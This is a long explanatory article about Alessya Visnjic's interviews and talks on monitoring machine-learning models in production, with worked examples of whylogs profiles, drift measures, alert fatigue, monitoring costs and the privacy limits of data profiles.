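# Alessya Visnjic's podcast interviews and conference talks on trustworthy AI in production

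## Who Alessya Visnjic is and where she has spoken

Alessya Visnjic is a software engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded WhyLabs, a Seattle company that sold tools for monitoring AI systems after their release, and led it as chief executive. In podcasts, panels and conference talks between 2020 and 2024, she argued that people gain or lose trust in an AI system during its daily operation, well after its builders have finished testing it. Much of what she said about reliable and responsible AI draws on her earlier job at Amazon, where she carried the pager that went off at night when a forecasting system made errors.

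### Basic terms

A machine-learning model is a program whose rules are derived from examples instead of written by a programmer. A shop might use one to decide how many umbrellas to order for next week. During training, an algorithm processes past sales, weather and prices, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions are close to what customers bought. Inference is running the trained model on new data, such as this week's figures, to produce a forecast. The model is in production once real users or business processes depend on it, as they do when the shop orders umbrellas based on the forecast.

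Ground truth is the correct answer for a prediction, here the number of umbrellas that customers went on to buy. It often arrives days or weeks after the prediction, and until then nobody can check the prediction against it. Data drift is a change over time in the distribution of the data a model receives (roughly, which values turn up and how often). If the shop opens branches in a much drier city, its sales data will drift, and the forecasts may or may not get worse.

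MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, covers the tools, practices and culture for running models reliably after they are built. The name is modeled on DevOps, an older movement that joined software development to operations so that teams could release code often without breaking things. Monitoring means tracking measurements of a running system and raising an alert when they change unexpectedly. WhyLabs called its field AI observability, a broader term that includes monitoring and refers to how well people can tell the state and health of an AI system from the data it produces.

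Up to 2022, Visnjic spoke mostly about models that forecast, score or classify. She later began to discuss large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt. SiliconANGLE's *Transforming organizational AI strategies* (2024) quotes her on how LLMs changed the building stage. A company no longer needs great resources to make its own model because it can tune an existing one, which puts AI applications within reach of "any developer".

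### From page speed to forecasts

Most of the public account of Alessya Visnjic's career comes from her own telling, in an interview that James Le recorded in August 2021 for his podcast Datacast. She grew up in Kazakhstan, moved to the United States during high school and studied applied mathematics at the University of Washington, where a course on climate modelling drew her to predictive models.

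She joined Amazon in 2008, while the company was rebuilding its software process so that teams could release code daily instead of weekly or monthly. She helped write automated testing tools, which cut pre-release checks from days or weeks to hours. She also worked on page speed. She recalled that some pages of the retail site took more than a minute to load at the time. Her project measured how quickly each component of a page loaded, detected slowdowns, and traced each one to a specific change in code or configuration so that engineers could undo or fix it.

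Her later proposals for AI follow the same routine of measuring continuously, noticing a change, finding its cause and fixing it. The routine suits AI less well than it suits web pages. Engineers can measure a page's loading time immediately, and slower is always worse. They can't measure a forecast's accuracy until the ground truth comes in, and a shift in the data behind the forecast may be harmless.

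Machine learning became popular again in 2012 with the success of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, was starting a research and development centre in Berlin. Visnjic moved there in the summer of 2013 as one of the first members of his team and its only technical programme manager. Her job was to connect the researchers with the business units that would use their models.

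In that role she launched a platform that forecast demand for a quarter of Amazon's global retail business, and she was on call for it. When a forecast was wrong, she took the call, sometimes in the middle of the night, and then spent evenings, weekends and the occasional holiday debugging. She told Datacast that a surprising number of machine-learning applications went wrong during holidays, especially those that depended on consumer patterns. This is probably because people shop differently then, and a model trained mainly on ordinary weeks has had little data from such periods. In the published interview, she didn't say how many calls she took or how much the errors cost. Her account is good evidence of the kind of failure she had in mind, but it doesn't show how common such failures were, even at Amazon.

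Visnjic learned another lesson from the internal machine-learning platform that she helped to build from 2015. Her department had six sub-teams around the world, each with its own tools for building models, releasing them and tracking their health. She thought a shared platform was an obvious improvement, but people would not switch. They finally did so because the platform gave them simpler access to Amazon's data, which they had struggled to get. She concluded that people change how they work only for a big incentive. This partly explains why WhyLabs later offered whylogs, its free library for making statistical summaries of data, as something a data scientist could add with about one line of code.

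She also took two leadership principles from Amazon, customer obsession and operational excellence, and told Datacast that they are "just synonyms of responsible AI". The phrase sums up her outlook well, but the principles are not quite the same as responsible AI. A lender's model can run without a fault, please the lender that bought it, and still turn down people who would have repaid. A team with excellent operations would notice this only if someone had decided beforehand to measure it.

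After Amazon she spent about a year as chief technology officer in residence at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. She built prototypes of tools for explaining, testing and monitoring models, checking them for bias and analysing their errors, and tried to judge which of these could become a product category. She also assessed unrelated ideas, including hearing aids that use deep learning to cancel noise. She asked practitioners at other companies about their systems and heard stories like hers. They kept having to ask why a model was not making the predictions they expected.

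Visnjic wanted to check whether Amazon was a special case, and by her account WhyLabs went on to talk to more than 150 data-science teams. However, teams that agree to meet somebody who is building monitoring tools probably have more trouble with monitoring than most.

She left to start WhyLabs in 2019 with Andy Dang and Sam Gracie, who had worked with her on the Amazon platform. GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under-the-radar acquisition* also lists Maria Karaivanova, formerly of the investment firm Madrona, as a founder. All four now work at Apple.

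The same conversations led Visnjic to start a practitioner group, Rsqrd AI, short for Robust and Responsible AI. Data scientists on small company teams had told her over coffee that they had nobody to compare notes with, so she began bringing them together, at first on the institute's roof. According to WhyLabs' *Opening Remarks With Alessya Visnjic*, the group grew from 200 to more than 600 members in its first year and had over 1,600 by its first summit, in January 2023, which drew an audience of nearly 900. The members were also more or less the people WhyLabs wanted as customers. The group's stated focus was on AI systems that "maintain their integrity" and on holding their builders accountable for the systems' impact.

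### Panels, talks and interviews

In August 2020 she sat on a panel about explainability, the field that tries to show why a model made a given prediction. TWIML's *Model Explainability Forum* (2020) lists her as Alessya Labzhinova, so a search under her present surname will miss it. TWIML's announcement described her company only as a "stealth" start-up, meaning one not yet announced to the public. The other panellists were the researchers Solon Barocas of Cornell and Microsoft, Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon, Hima Lakkaraju of Harvard and Kush Varshney of IBM, which supported the event. Visnjic was the only start-up founder on the panel.

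The panel discussed how to fit explanations to the people who need them, and counterfactual explanations, which show what would have had to be different for the model to reach another decision. It also covered law and policy, and attacks on the explanation methods themselves. TWIML's reading list includes a paper by Slack and colleagues on fooling LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for estimating which inputs drove a prediction. Explainability aims to build trust by accounting for single decisions, while monitoring follows the behaviour of the whole system over time. Visnjic had built prototypes of both kinds at the Allen Institute and founded her company on monitoring. Her reasons for that choice may well have come up on the panel, but TWIML's write-up quotes none of the speakers.

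Her conference talks focused more on the product. At @Scale, an engineering conference, she presented whylogs as a way to log terabytes of data, along with the WhyLabs platform that ran on top of it. *Large Scale Data & ML Monitoring with whylogs*, a talk she gave at the clothing retailer Stitch Fix in October 2022, covered the library's architecture. Her undated *Opening Keynote Address* was about using an open-source library to monitor vision models that run on a fleet of devices. She also spoke at Data + AI Summit and MLOps World. Class Central's *The Critical Missing Component in the Production ML Stack* describes a 34-minute MLOps World talk on data logging. It gives no speaker or date, but the title closely matches a phrase in Le's notes on his interview with her.

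The interviews range more widely. The two longest texts come from the summer of 2021, one from DataFramed, a podcast from the training company DataCamp, and the other from Datacast. In 2022 she gave Techstrong TV a 16-minute video interview, *AI With Certainty* (2022). That June she discussed customers and hiring plans in *AI in Action E349*, which Valentine (2022) introduced, and the difference between healthy data and a healthy model in The Cloudcast's *Observability for Machine Learning*. The Cloudcast interview's date, 15 June, comes from a listing of the same episode as The Enterprise AI Show's *Observability for Machine Learning* (2022). In October 2022 the podcaster Prateek Joshi interviewed her for 51 minutes. According to Joshi (2022), in *AI observability, being a founder, measuring the ROI of a product*, their topics included how AI models fail and how to measure the return on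 her product.

By 2024 she was speaking about LLM security, as WhyLabs moved into guardrails, which check prompts and responses as they pass. She discussed LLM security that March on theCUBE, SiliconANGLE's video channel. Data Science Dojo's *Understanding AI observability in LLM applications* announces an undated conversation on a similar topic with Raja Iqbal, the training company's chief executive. The schedule in WiDS Puget Sound's *Women in Data Science Puget Sound 2024* (2024) lists her as the afternoon keynote speaker on 14 May 2024. The latest dated record is AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Alessya Visnjic* (2024), which lists her as a speaker on a responsible AI panel on 8 October 2024.

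| Date | Appearance | Format | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date uncertain | @Scale | Conference talk | Logging data at large scale | Abstract, video |
| 17 August 2020 | TWIML forum, as Alessya Labzhinova | Panel | Explainability | Recording, description, reading list |
| July 2021 | DataFramed | Podcast | MLOps | Full transcript |
| Recorded August 2021 | Datacast, episode 89 | Podcast | Career, observability, data logging | Audio, edited highlights |
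| Date uncertain | Data + AI Summit; MLOps World | Conference talks | Data logging (MLOps World) | For MLOps World, a video and the Class Central description |
| 2 May 2022 | Techstrong TV | Video interview | WhyLabs and observability | Video, one-line description |
| 6 June 2022 | AI in Action, introduced by Valentine | Podcast | WhyLabs, its customers and hiring | Audio, topic list |
| 15 June 2022 | The Cloudcast, show 626 | Podcast | Data health and model health | Audio, show notes with the hosts' questions |
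| 11 October 2022 | Stitch Fix Algo Hour | Talk | Architecture of whylogs | Abstract, recording |
| 20 October 2022 | Joshi's podcast | Podcast | Model failure, return on investment | Audio, topic list |
| January 2023 | Rsqrd AI summit, on WhyLabs' site | Opening remarks | The practitioner group | Video, summary |
| 12 March 2024 | theCUBE, from SiliconANGLE | Video interview | LLMs and security | Video, article with quotations |
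| 14 May 2024 | WiDS Puget Sound | Keynote | "Towards Robust and Responsible AI" | Title, short biography |
| 8 October 2024 | Generative AI Week, in the listing by AI, Data & Analytics Network | Panel | Responsible generative AI | Listing only |

Visnjic is not on the speaker list for MLOps Community's *LLMs in Production* (2023), and searches under both of her surnames found no recordings of her by that group and no appearances from 2025 or 2026. Her co-founder Andy Dang was the guest on the Data Engineering Podcast's April 2022 episode about whylogs, so the arguments in it are his.

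### How reliable the record is

DataFramed is the most reliable source because readers can check her exact words alongside the questions she was answering. Le turned the Datacast conversation, which ran for over an hour, into first-person passages under his own headings. He seems to have kept close to her speech, since transcription errors remain, such as a web page component going "from floating quickly to clouding slower", where she must have said "loading". But he chose what to include. His notes mark nearly four minutes on what makes an AI solution robust and responsible, and no heading in the highlights matches that segment, though some of her answer probably went into the passage on observability. Those minutes are worth hearing in full for anyone interested in her idea of responsible AI.

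SiliconANGLE mixes quotation with paraphrase. The quotations deserve more weight but still need some care. In one, Visnjic recommends the "OS top 10" for large language models, evidently a mishearing of OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common security risks.

The text for most of the other appearances comes from a host, an organiser or the company. According to Valentine's introduction, a business without visibility into its models risks damage "because the model stops working and you don't even know". Visnjic may think this too, but it is promotional copy, and quoting it as hers would be inaccurate.

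She also had a product to sell throughout this period. WhyLabs raised $10 million in 2021, the year of her two fullest interviews, and GeekWire cites a valuation of $37 million after that round. Her descriptions of what goes wrong with models are easier to credit because they draw partly on years when she had no monitoring company, but the solutions she describes coincide with what WhyLabs offered. Her hosts rarely pressed her on this. The Cloudcast's published questions cover her background, the typical set of tools and how listeners can get started, but not when monitoring fails or what it costs. One of the show's sponsors was New Relic, which also sold monitoring products.

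## What she argued about monitoring models in production

Visnjic starts from the premise that a model can get worse with no change to its code, because its data changes, while ordinary software that nobody touches mostly keeps working as before. Her example was speech recognition, which worsened when people wore masks. Masks muffle speech, and the models had presumably learned mostly from people who weren't wearing them.

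Teams are often slow to notice such a decline because ground truth, the correct answer for each prediction, usually arrives late. Visnjic therefore wanted teams to record a model's inputs and outputs and to treat an unexpected change in either as a warning. Engineers who disagree with her mostly accept the recording but doubt that a change in the data is enough reason to alert anybody.

### Observability, data health and model health

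In Datacast's *Observable, Robust, and Responsible AI with Alessya Visnjic*, Visnjic defined observability as whether "a human can figure out the state and the health" of a system from its outputs, and she thought machine-learning systems were not observable enough. A model that goes wrong returns a number that looks like any other, without the error message that a web server usually returns when it breaks down.

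She distinguished data health from model health on The Cloudcast. Data health is whether the inputs are complete, in the right format and spread over the usual range of values. Model health is the quality of the predictions. If a weather service starts sending the umbrella shop temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, data health fails first, and then the forecasts get worse. But model health can also fail while data health is fine. After a large local employer closes, a lender's new applicants may look the same on paper as last year's but repay less often. Engineers call this change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer concept drift, and a monitor that checks only the inputs can't detect it.

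Visnjic sorted good MLOps practice into three patterns: reproducibility, robustness and transparency. For the umbrella shop, reproducibility would mean the team can rebuild last month's model and get the same forecasts. Robustness would mean the forecasts stay reliable when a sensor fails or a holiday arrives. Transparency would mean people can see what the system is doing. Records of inputs and outputs help with all three, but for reproducibility the team also needs to keep its code and training data.

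She also wanted teams to keep non-technical experts informed, since a model often takes over decisions those experts used to make. She told Datacast that when a model makes thousands of predictions a minute, the team has to work out which groups of users a change affects and ask the experts whether they would expect it. A buyer at the shop might recognise that a music festival had caused a jump in sales, which the engineers couldn't have learned from the sales figures.

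### From telemetry to debugging

The design she described on Datacast has five steps:

1. The team collects telemetry, the measurements that a running system gives off. For a model, these cover the inputs, the predictions and, once ground truth arrives, the accuracy.
2. It stores them in a database by batch or by hour, so that anyone can look up last week's distribution of a feature (an input variable) without rerunning the system.
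3. Software searches each series of measurements for anomalies over time.
4. It displays the anomalies and notifies the people responsible.
5. They find the cause and fix it.

According to WhyLabs' documentation, its platform handled the third step by default by comparing each new profile with a baseline, such as the previous seven days, and calculating a single number for the distance between them. It then checked whether that distance was unusual. If recent distances averaged 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the team set its limit at three standard deviations, any day with a distance above 0.07 would raise an alert.

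Which changes trigger an alert depends on the baseline. If the baseline moves forward with the data, a slow change over several months may never raise an alert. A fixed baseline, such as the training data, will reveal the slow change but also produce alerts about every harmless change since training. For seasonal data, the platform offered a forecasting method that learned from the last 30 days by default. That is long enough to learn a weekly pattern, but the run-up to Christmas would look abnormal every year, whether or not the model was performing well. Visnjic's pager at Amazon also tended to go off during holidays.

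### How whylogs summarises data

Data scientists kept telling Visnjic that they couldn't answer simple questions, such as what their model's inputs had looked like the day before, without rerunning the system or pulling and processing a large amount of data. Ordinary software keeps log files for such questions, and she wanted an equivalent for data.

whylogs reads the data once as it passes and writes a profile. For each column, the profile holds the number of records and missing values, the data types, the minimum, maximum and mean, an estimate of how many different values there are, and an approximate distribution.

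Profiles must be light because whylogs runs on the same machines that process the data. In WhyLabs' *whylogs*, the company puts the extra computing work at under 1% in most cases and about 5% for the very largest systems. The work also has to fit around data that arrives on many machines at different times, so profiles must be mergeable. Here are two hourly profiles of the value of a shop's orders:

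| Statistic | 9–10 am | 10–11 am | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values recorded | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Values missing | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Smallest | $5 | $8 | $5 |
| Largest | $60 | $900 | $900 |
| Mean | $20 | $40 | $35 |

If one hour has 100 orders averaging $20 and the next has 300 averaging $40, the mean across both hours is $35, not $30, because the second hour has three times as many orders. whylogs can calculate this from the two hourly profiles without going back to the orders. Merged profiles also stay roughly the same size as the originals, so a month of hourly profiles can become one small monthly profile.

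Medians are harder to merge because two hourly medians aren't enough to calculate the median for both hours together. whylogs therefore keeps a compressed approximation of the whole distribution and merges that. WhyLabs' *Merging Profiles* gives an example with 945 sales records split into three parts. The merged mean price matched the true mean to at least 12 decimal places, while the median came out as 80.6 with one merging method and 81.2 with another. A difference of that size rarely matters for monitoring.

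### Measuring drift

One of the drift measures in whylogs is the Hellinger distance, which the WhyLabs platform used by default. (The free library uses other tests unless the user chooses this one.) It compares the share of records in each category, or bin, at two times. NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, from the makers of another monitoring library, gives the formula:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √[ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ]

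Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the old and new data in bin i. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose 90% of customers paid by card last month and 10% paid in cash, and this month the split is 70/30. The square roots of these proportions are 0.949 and 0.316 for last month, and 0.837 and 0.548 for this month. The differences are 0.112 and −0.231, and their squares add up to 0.066. Taking the square root gives 0.257, and dividing by √2 gives a distance of about 0.18. According to WhyLabs' *Drift Algorithm Configuration*, whylogs labels a distance below 0.15 as no drift, from 0.15 to 0.4 as possible drift, and above 0.4 as drift, so this change counts as possible drift.

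A shift of the same 20 percentage points from 50/50 to 30/70 gives a distance of only 0.145, which whylogs would label as no drift, because the measure is more sensitive to changes in rare categories. The distance also doesn't depend on the model, so it is 0.18 whether the forecast relies heavily on payment method or doesn't use it at all.

### Profiles and samples

A simpler way to keep a record of data is to store a random sample of it. The abstract of Visnjic's @Scale talk lists data sampling among approaches that had "proven ineffective" for logging at scale. A quotation on the WhyLabs site compares sampling to "rolling the dice".

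Two WhyLabs employees, Backus and Herman, tested the claim in *Data Logging*. They drew 100,000 records from a known distribution and profiled them, then took a random sample of the same size in bytes as the profile. They compared both with the exact answers and averaged the results over 24 runs. The profiles were more accurate on every measure and for every distribution. This is partly by design. whylogs reads all the records and tracks the minimum, maximum and mean exactly, so a sample can't beat it on those. Matching the two by size is fair if storage is the main constraint, but many teams can store a much larger sample.

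Suppose 50 of 100,000 rows are missing a price, and the team keeps a random 1% of rows. Each bad row has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance of missing all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. A profile of the full data counts all 50. The sample of 1,000 rows does work well for estimating the average price. If prices have a standard deviation of $50, the sample average will typically be within about $1.60 of the true average.

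So it's misleading to say that random sampling distorts distributions, because the average share of malformed rows over many samples would be correct. But a single sample is noisy about rare cases. It will most likely contain no malformed rows, and if it contains one, the apparent rate will be twice the true one. Some other statistics are biased. The largest value in a sample can be lower than the true maximum but never higher, and a sample tends to contain too few different values. In a data conference talk described in Data Council's *Observability at the Long Tail*, Herman made the narrower and more accurate claim that sampling fails for rare events.

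Samples also keep information that standard profiles lose. A standard profile summarises each column separately, so it can't show that all the missing prices came from one supplier. An engineer with a few of the bad rows might see that immediately. A team can reasonably keep profiles to detect problems and a sample to investigate them.

### Drift alerts and alert fatigue

The main objection to Visnjic's approach comes from engineers who have had to respond to the alerts. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who ran models in fields from banking to self-driving cars. The most common complaint was about alerts that went off while the model was performing adequately. One engineer said that people ignored most alerts and that "90% of them aren't immediate". Visnjic remembers on-call work very differently from this engineer, who could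 recall only one time in years when a critical problem had meant getting up at night.

If a team checks 100 columns a day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the team will get at least one false alarm on about 63% of days, assuming the checks are independent. People who get false alarms that often start silencing alarms, and may then miss a real failure.

The engineers weren't very worried about slow drift either, because they retrained their models often, in one case every day. They worried more about missing or corrupted data and about ground truth arriving late. One called the delay the "number one problem" and couldn't see why monitoring tools didn't address it.

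Their alternative was to monitor outcomes. A team can track accuracy as the ground truth arrives, or business results such as clicks and subscriptions, and raise an alert when these fall below an agreed level. If the ground truth takes too long to arrive, the team can pay people to label some recent data, though one engineer spent two to three years building a process for this.

Shankar supports observability too. MLOps Community's *Towards Observability for ML Pipelines* describes Shankar's prototype, mltrace, which tracks data through a whole system and lets people ask questions about it afterwards. One of the engineers in the interview study said that there was no sure way to know when a model was underperforming, and that the closest thing was "a very high degree of observability into every part of their pipeline". Shankar and Visnjic therefore disagree mainly about what should trigger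 an alert.

Experiments can show whether a drift alarm predicts a loss of accuracy, which interviews can't. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested two models for tabular data on 14 datasets, some with harmful shifts and some with harmless ones. They point out that a detector that only compares new data with old can't tell the two kinds apart, so it is prone to false alarms when the data has changed harmlessly.

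Nguyen and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't need labels for the new data. It briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small set of labeled examples. These two aims conflict when the data is familiar, which keeps the error on the labeled examples high. They conflict less when the data has shifted badly, so the detector raises an alarm if that error is unusually low. It matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms on harmless ones. However, the researchers chose one of its settings using data they already knew had shifted, which a team in production wouldn't have.

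Another approach is to let drift trigger a check instead of an alarm. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) tested a monitor that responds to changed inputs by buying more ground-truth labels. After a harmless shift, it kept buying almost every label available, which would be very expensive. A revised version accepted the new data as normal once the labels showed that the model's error was still acceptable. By the end of the test, it was buying fewer than 1% of labels, and it still raised the same alarms about harmful shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) goes further and bases the alarm itself on whether the model's error has risen too far above its normal level.

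Some alarms go off when there is no drift. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which every daily batch came from the same census data. The population stability index, a drift measure common in credit scoring, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the defaults in whylogs, raised false alarms on an average of less than one day. That looks too low, since a test with a 5% false-alarm rate should go off about 1.5 times in 30 days even on a single column. The population stability index result for small batches is more believable, and Hellinger distance has a similar weakness. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.15, which is the whylogs threshold for possible drift.

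Good evidence also supports Visnjic, some of it from forecasting, the field she came from. *DriftGuard* (2026) found that mild drift in supply-chain forecasts raised the error from 4.8% to 12.6% of demand, and severe drift raised it to 21.7%. A combination of detectors caught 97.8% of the cases, after 4.2 days on average, and retraining cut the error to 6.9% and 9.8% respectively. But the study was about concept drift, which changes the right answers and so is likely to do harm. It shows that early detection can be valuable when drift is harmful, but not how much of the drift in an ordinary business is harmful.

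These results support Visnjic's view on recording the data and the engineers' view on alerts. Clear errors, such as an empty column, justify an immediate alert. A shift in a distribution is usually better treated as a reason to check accuracy. In the case of the masks, a company that noticed a change in the sound of its recordings could have sent a few hundred to human transcribers and found out within days whether recognition had got worse. The argument for drift alerts is strongest where such a check isn't possible. For example, a lender may wait years to find out who repays, so a change in its applicants may be the only early warning it gets.

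It is still unclear how well this kind of monitoring works in real companies. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, and only nine were evaluated in live production.

### What monitoring can't explain

Visnjic admitted that explainability, fairness and causality were still unsolved for operations. This matters most for the last step of her design, because an alert may show that the shop's weather data changed on the day its forecasts got worse, but it can't show that one caused the other. Naveed and colleagues found that tools have automated much of the detection, but people still do most of the investigation. Fairness has a similar problem, since a profile of all applicants can look stable while a lender's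 model gets worse for a small group of them.

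## What she said reliable AI costs and saves

Monitoring takes money and engineers' time, so Visnjic had to persuade companies that it was worth paying for. She argued that a model makes or loses money only once it is in production, yet companies often plan only as far as the launch. She told Datacast that many companies deploying their first models didn't yet know how hard they would be to operate, and lacked the resources to build tools like Amazon's.

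AIwire's *AI Observability Platform Vendor WhyLabs Closes $10M Series A Funding Round* (2021) quotes her as saying that companies must make sure their deployed models "realize ROI" (return on investment). Around the same time, a WhyLabs spokesperson told GeekWire that "the challenges begin once the machine learning system is live". Engineers outside the company had found this too. One recalls in *6 Little-Known Challenges After Deploying Machine Learning* thinking that deployment was the hard part, then realising that machine learning "gets harder after deployment".

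### How a failing model loses money

The O'Reilly textbook chapter *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* describes a company whose demand forecasts gradually got worse. The model overestimated demand for some items, which expired unsold, and underestimated it for others, which cost the company sales. Staff corrected the forecasts by hand until the forecasts were too poor to use. The company then had to choose between paying its consultants a very large sum for an update, paying new consultants even more, and hiring its own team. It had apparently made no plan for the model's upkeep, the mistake Visnjic warned about.

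In VentureBeat's *ML observability platform WhyLabs raises $10M to monitor models and data*, Visnjic said that with AI "most issues originate in the data that the models consume". Her co-founder Andy Dang put the share at 70% in SE Radio's *Andy Dang on AI/ML Observability* (2022), citing a survey of practitioners that the founders did before starting WhyLabs. That figure comes from a company that sold data monitoring, and "data" could mean anything from an empty column to a change in customers' habits. But the engineers in the interview study by Shankar and colleagues, who had no product to sell, also worried about missing and corrupted data.

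An error costs more the longer it goes unnoticed, because software keeps acting on it. In a case study of an unnamed Fortune 500 financial company, WhyLabs put the cost of a model failure at millions of dollars in lost revenue. One team there ran 45 models with almost no automated monitoring, so a model could have been failing for months before anyone knew. The engineers usually heard about problems from the people using the predictions, then spent hours debugging instead of building new models. Visnjic, who had lost many nights and weekends to debugging at Amazon, counted this time as a cost too.

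Companies also waste money on AI before launch. VentureBeat cites a study in which 47% of projects never got past testing and 28% of the rest failed after launch, or about 15 of every 100 projects started. A company with that record might gain more from choosing its projects better than from monitoring them. However, a project that ends in testing mostly wastes development work, while a failure in production can also lose customers.

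### When monitoring pays for itself

The return on a monitoring tool depends heavily on how much money a failing model loses per hour. Joshi's description of his interview with Visnjic lists return on investment as a topic but gives no method or figures, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a company has six incidents a year, and a tool cuts detection time for each one from 48 hours to 4. That saves 264 hours a year. The tool costs $60,000 a year, and its false alarms take up $50,000 worth of engineers' time.

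| Invented example, per year | Failure loses $2,000 per hour | Failure loses $50 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided (264 hours) | $528,000 | $13,200 |
| Cost of the tool | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Net result | gain of $418,000 | loss of $96,800 |

The tool breaks even when a failure costs about $417 per hour. A failure in an online retailer's main demand forecast could easily cost more than that, but one in a model that sorts internal documents probably wouldn't.

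The invented price of $60,000 is plausible. TrustRadius' *WhyLabs Pricing Plan Options* lists paid plans at $50 and $100 per model per month, so $60,000 would have covered 50 models for a year at the higher rate. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists a "Lite" version of Fiddler AI, a competing tool, at $24,000 for 12 months. At that price, the break-even point would fall to about $280 per hour.

The example assumes the tool catches every incident. If it caught only half, the gain would drop from $418,000 to $154,000. The example also assumes the company would otherwise do nothing, which is unrealistic. Visnjic told AIwire that most of WhyLabs' competition came from "manual, homebuilt tools", and nearly every team she talked to had some notebooks or simple reports for spotting problems.

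Suppose the company's own engineers could write basic checks for empty columns and missing files that cut detection time to 8 hours and cost $30,000 a year, including false alarms. The net gain would be $450,000, which is more than the bought tool would bring, even though the homemade checks are slower. The bought tool would then be worth its price only if it also caught expensive failures that the basic checks missed.

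### The evidence for WhyLabs' figures

WhyLabs' home page promised dashboards that "reduce time to resolution of AI issues by 10x". WhyLabs' *Observe* says customers had already achieved this tenfold improvement, while the product description in G2's *WhyLabs Reviews* claims a twentyfold one. WhyLabs' *AI Control Center* is inconsistent about how much manual work the product would automate, promising "over 80%" in one paragraph and "as much as 80%" in another. Neither the home page nor the product page explains how the company measured these savings.

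The customer stories don't include the missing measurements. The one about the financial company reports that teams used to learn of problems late and now get alerts at once, but it gives no resolution times from before or after. It also gives inconsistent figures for the number of models (more than 300 and more than 380) and teams (20 and 13). It reports that the company compared 13 vendors and ran a trial before choosing WhyLabs, which suggests that a careful buyer saw some value in the product.

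Another story is about Airspace, which delivers urgent shipments such as human organs. Airspace considered building its own monitoring but decided this would distract its engineers from more important work. One engineer told WhyLabs that the monitors were finding issues "that we might have never known about". Finding those issues is a benefit, but it doesn't show that anyone fixed problems ten times faster.

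Other sellers have published somewhat more specific claims. Datadog, a general software-monitoring company, quotes an AccuWeather employee saying that responding to a data incident used to take 60 to 90 minutes and now takes "a couple of minutes". Fiddler AI's *Leading Consumer Lending Platform Delivers Trusted ML Solutions Using AI Observability* claims that a lender saved over 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time job. Monte Carlo, which monitors data, commissioned Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Monte Carlo’s Data + AI Observability Platform*, a study of its customers' potential returns. Companies that sell monitoring tools published or paid for all of this evidence.

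### Why companies didn't buy

Visnjic thought bureaucracy was the main obstacle to selling monitoring tools. After talking to more than 150 data-science teams, she told Datacast that they wanted such tools but found procurement "a mystery". They didn't know who had to approve a purchase, and many didn't want to find out. Approval was especially hard to get because a monitoring tool handles the data a company guards most closely.

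WhyLabs tried to get around this by profiling data on the customer's own machines and sending only the resulting statistics to its online service. Visnjic said data scientists could skip the procurement process because the statistics "do not contain any confidential, proprietary information".

*How one cloud provider monitors AI performance remotely* agrees that worries about complexity and privacy keep many teams from monitoring their models. It praises WhyLabs' approach but says complete privacy may not be possible for some tasks. It appeared on the site of DeepLearning.AI, Andrew Ng's education company. Ng's investment fund had backed WhyLabs.

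Procurement is probably only part of the explanation. Managers may refuse to buy a tool their data scientists like because they consider it too expensive for what it adds to the company's own scripts. The data scientists could see that refusal as red tape.

### What a profile can reveal

Her claim about confidentiality was too strong. According to WhyLabs' *Data Privacy*, a profile includes each column's sum, minimum, maximum and most frequent values (128 by default). The maximum of a salary column is somebody's exact salary, and in a small company it may be obvious whose. The frequent values of an email column are actual email addresses. Even an address that occurs only once can appear, because the default minimum count for the frequent-values summary is one, according to WhyLabs' technical reference for the library.

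Small groups are riskier still. If a profile covers one person, the minimum, maximum and mean are all that person's value. Comparing two profiles can also expose someone. Suppose 20 employees earn $1,600,000 in total, and the total rises to $1,695,000 after one person joins. If nobody else's pay has changed, the new employee earns $95,000.

A profile can also reveal business secrets without identifying anyone. The merged profile of the shop's orders in the previous section had 400 orders with a mean of $35, so a competitor who saw it could work out that the shop took $14,000 in two hours.

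WhyLabs said profiles contain no sensitive information and that nobody can use them to reconstruct the original data. But on the same page, it advised customers with highly sensitive data to encrypt column names and category values first. It also made customers responsible for not sending inappropriate personal data.

Sending profiles is still much safer than sending raw records. Someone who stole the profiles wouldn't get complete records, and usually couldn't connect a value in one column with a value in another. Customers could also inspect the profiles and choose which statistics to collect. A hospital, for example, could leave out the frequent values for diagnoses and avoid profiling very small groups of patients. But somebody has to make these choices, so it would be unwise to skip the security review that often comes with procurement.

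### The objection to a separate tool

Some engineers objected to buying a special tool for AI at all. In MLOps Community's *MLOps Critiques Recap* (2024), the machine-learning engineer Matthijs Brouns pointed out that a model is a small part of a product and the software around it needs monitoring too. He called "monitoring in different tools" horrendous. If the umbrella shop's forecasts fail because a server has crashed, an engineer with two dashboards may waste time looking at the wrong one.

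Visnjic told VentureBeat that the tools people use for ordinary software are "not suitable for AI applications". A general tool can show that a server is responding in 50 milliseconds while the model on it returns nonsense. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Google offered monitoring for models, but she told AIwire that it was specific to their own products, whereas WhyLabs worked on any platform. That difference matters much more to a company that runs models on several clouds than to one that uses a single provider.

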